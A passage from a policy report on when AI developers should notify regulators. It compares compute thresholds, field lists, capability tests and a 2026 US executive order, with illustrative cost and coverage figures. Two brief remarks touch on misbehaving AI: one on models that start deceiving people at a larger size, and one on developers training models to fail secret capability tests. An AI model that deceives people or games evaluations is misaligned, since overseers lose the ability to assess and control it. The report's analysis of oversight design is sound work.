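If a model behaves in an unexpectedly risky way during training, the developer must stop, tell the regulator and publish an alert for other researchers.

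A national regulator would set the risk categories with expert advice and revise them regularly. A licensing body or a recognised peer-review process would grant permission. The chart does not show who would decide which category a planned model belongs to. This matters because a low rating ends the process before any test.

A government could turn the scheme into a notification duty by keeping the logs and dropping the need for permission. The order of the steps suits general-purpose models, because officials would first hear about the chatbot as a large model and hear again if the company began to specialise it in virology. They would not have to guess its uses in advance, and the test of the minimal version would give them some evidence before the most expensive part of the run.

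The scheme's drawback is that it misses cases. Only developers of large models enter it, so the virus model, the cheap training method and perhaps the laboratory's agents stay outside. In the illustrative calculation, an innovation criterion at the entrance misses six of the 20 important projects, and asking about fields later can't recover any of them. The scheme raises no more false alarms than the innovation criterion's 98, but each takes longer to handle because the developer keeps reporting at every step.

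Avin also lists threats the scheme does not address, including national security uses, unknown but well-resourced attackers, and models that begin to deceive people without warning at the next size up. In 2023, most of the legal groundwork had not begun, including a law to set up a national regulator.

### Frontier models selected by cyber ability

US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 combines the criteria differently. It is about frontier models, but whether its review applies to a model depends on the model's ability in one field, cyber security. The order directed officials to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other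 officials.

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of other users. Developers need the option to ask, which resembles an advance ruling, because they cannot see the tests.

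A test of ability is better than a compute threshold for a model that already exists. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a benchmark of this kind a sturdier foundation for review than the 2023 order. But a test is worse for early warning, because the developer must already have a working model. Even with working models, only the chatbot of the six invented projects would have a good chance of qualifying, and only if it turned out to be good at hacking. The virus model would not qualify, however dangerous it was.

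In the illustrative calculation, the order most resembles the "both" rule, which produces 8.4 useful notices and about 20 false alarms. But those figures assume a list of several fields and full compliance. If one eligible developer in five declined to take part, the useful notices would fall to 6.7, and the restriction to cyber security would reduce them further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

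A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) is more concerned about who decides. The NSA helps write the tests and judges the results, so no outside expert can correct its mistakes. Wrongly qualifying a model wastes its developer's time and officials' effort, and wrongly failing to qualify one lets it reach users without safeguards. The memo proposes having the tests run by government-funded research centres, which already do secret work and cannot take AI companies' money. The centres would report whether a model exceeds each standard, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the NSA would still make the decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards.

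If an independent check covered only ten models a year, the running cost alone would be $2–5 million per model, far more than any notice costs in the earlier estimates. But a false alarm about a frontier model can delay a product worth billions, so the check could pay for itself if it prevented even a few mistakes.

Secrecy makes the scheme hard to judge. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the government disclosed in October after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The government withheld a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners for a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were using the category more than a month before they finished the framework. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026),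 the large companies have read the rules, but open-source developers were largely left out.

The government has good reason to hide the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, but less reason to hide who should come forward. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a compute or capability screen, updated over time, that developers can use to see whether they face review. A notification duty would need a similar published screen, because it would be unfair to punish a company for failing to apply a rule it has never seen.

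The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the company had approval for a broad launch. The think tank is close to the Democrats and openly distrusts the administration, but these events give companies a strong reason to take part. Such pressure may reduce missed cases, but it makes each false alarm more damaging. OpenAI's limited release lasted at least 12 days, whereas a company that only had to notify the government could have launched at once.

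Its legal basis is also weak. As Just Security notes, the order invokes no statute that would allow a compulsory permit scheme, so an administration that wanted one would have to find existing authority or ask Congress for a law.

### Short notices and long ones

A government can also keep a broad trigger but require less detail from most developers. LawAI recommends using compute as a first filter and capability tests to complement it, with different requirements for different tiers of developers. A notification duty could similarly require a short notice for all advanced work and a fuller one for advanced work in listed fields.

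The authority would set the compute threshold and the list of fields, and developers would apply them to their own work. In the illustrative calculation, the innovation criterion produces 112 notices, and 28 of these projects are also in a listed field. If a short notice takes 2.5 hours and a fuller one takes another 80, as in the earlier cost example, developers would spend 280 + 2,240 = 2,520 hours a year when only those 28 projects need the fuller notice as well. If all 112 needed it, developers would spend 9,240 hours.

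This design still misses six of the 20 important projects, because a project's field matters only if the project counts as advanced. Extending the short notice to everything that meets either criterion would reduce the number missed to 2.4, but it would add 180 notices and 450 hours, or 125 hours for each additional useful notice. That burden seems small, but developers would then file only the short notice for the virus model, although officials would probably have more questions about it than about the chatbot.

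Officials could instead read all 292 short notices and choose which developers must answer the long questionnaire. If they chose 40, the total would be 730 + 3,200 = 3,930 hours, and they could include the virus model and leave out the hospital. Developers would have less certainty, because they could not know beforehand whether they would be chosen. The authority would also need staff who could recognise a worrying project from a page of text, and any project they overlooked would in practice be a missed case, even though its developer had reported it.

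Toner and Fist describe a choice between a very narrow definition, with extra criteria to bring in more models, and a broad one from which companies can exempt themselves. The first option works like the "either" rule. Their suggested extra criteria include test scores, the money or energy used to build a model, and how widely people use it, though officials learn about usage too late for it to give early warning.

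The broad net works more like "both", because a project is exempt if it fails the second condition. The listed fields contain 208 projects. If developers of projects with nothing advanced about them could claim the exemption without telling the authority, it would lose 3.6 of its 12 useful notices along with most of the false alarms. If they had to send one line claiming the exemption, officials could at least check a few of the claims.

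A short notice also gives developers less reason to dodge the threshold. Toner and Fist expect strict duties to lead AI developers to count compute creatively, the way many people split large payments to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them.

### Review dates and broad principles

However the two criteria are combined, the compute threshold and the list of fields go out of date. LawAI suggests that legislators state the law's purpose in the text, schedule periodic reviews, and name a body with the information and expertise to make updates.

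If compute needs keep falling threefold each year and a new rule takes 240 days, then even with yearly reviews, the compute threshold would be about six times too high by the time its replacement took effect. A list of fields changes more slowly, so a review every two or three years might be enough, provided officials can add urgent entries in between.

Review dates can also slip, as the deadline for the new US pathogen policy did, so the law should specify what happens if nobody acts. If the trigger lapses, officials receive no notices. If it stays the same, it gradually covers less of what it was meant to cover. The law could instead change the trigger automatically, for example by halving a threshold each year unless the authority sets another figure. This would preserve early warning and give developers an incentive to make sure the review took place, but it would also produce more false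 alarms.

Reviews can cover models as well as triggers. Under Avin's blueprint, auditors would reassess a released model at regular intervals, because new tools or new knowledge could make an old model more dangerous. A notification duty could similarly require developers to report a model again when they learn that people have found a dangerous use for it.

A broad principle needs fewer updates than a list. Legislators could require developers to report any AI work that a competent developer would expect to make serious harm substantially easier. This would cover the virus model, and also the cheap training method if its inventors understood what they had found. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators of frontier AI mostly start with high-level principles, closely supervise how companies follow them, and replace them with specific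 rules as knowledge improves. They acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, while specific rules can become outdated quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording without serving the purpose.

Their advice concerns safety measures and applies only partly to a notification trigger. A regulator can correct a company it supervises for interpreting a safety principle too loosely. But if a company wrongly decides that a notification duty doesn't apply, the regulator may never hear of the project. The advice also assumes that developers can handle uncertainty about the rules. A frontier laboratory with its own lawyers probably can, but a university group or a ten-person company may report everything or avoid the field.

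A law could therefore set different reporting criteria for different developers. Companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold would have to report research covered by the broad principle, and everyone else only research covered by a published number or list. The principle would then apply to perhaps a dozen companies that officials already know and can question. The law would still miss small teams whose work is on no list, including the inventors of the cheap training method if they did not expect a tenfold saving.

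Industry's strongest complaint about all these devices is that a company planning a run of many months needs to know which rule will apply when it ends. Legislators can address much of this by setting review dates in advance, publishing each change six months before it takes effect, and judging each project by the trigger in force when it began. Developers could exploit the last provision by starting many projects just before a change, so it should expire for each project after a year or when the developer substantially enlarges the project.
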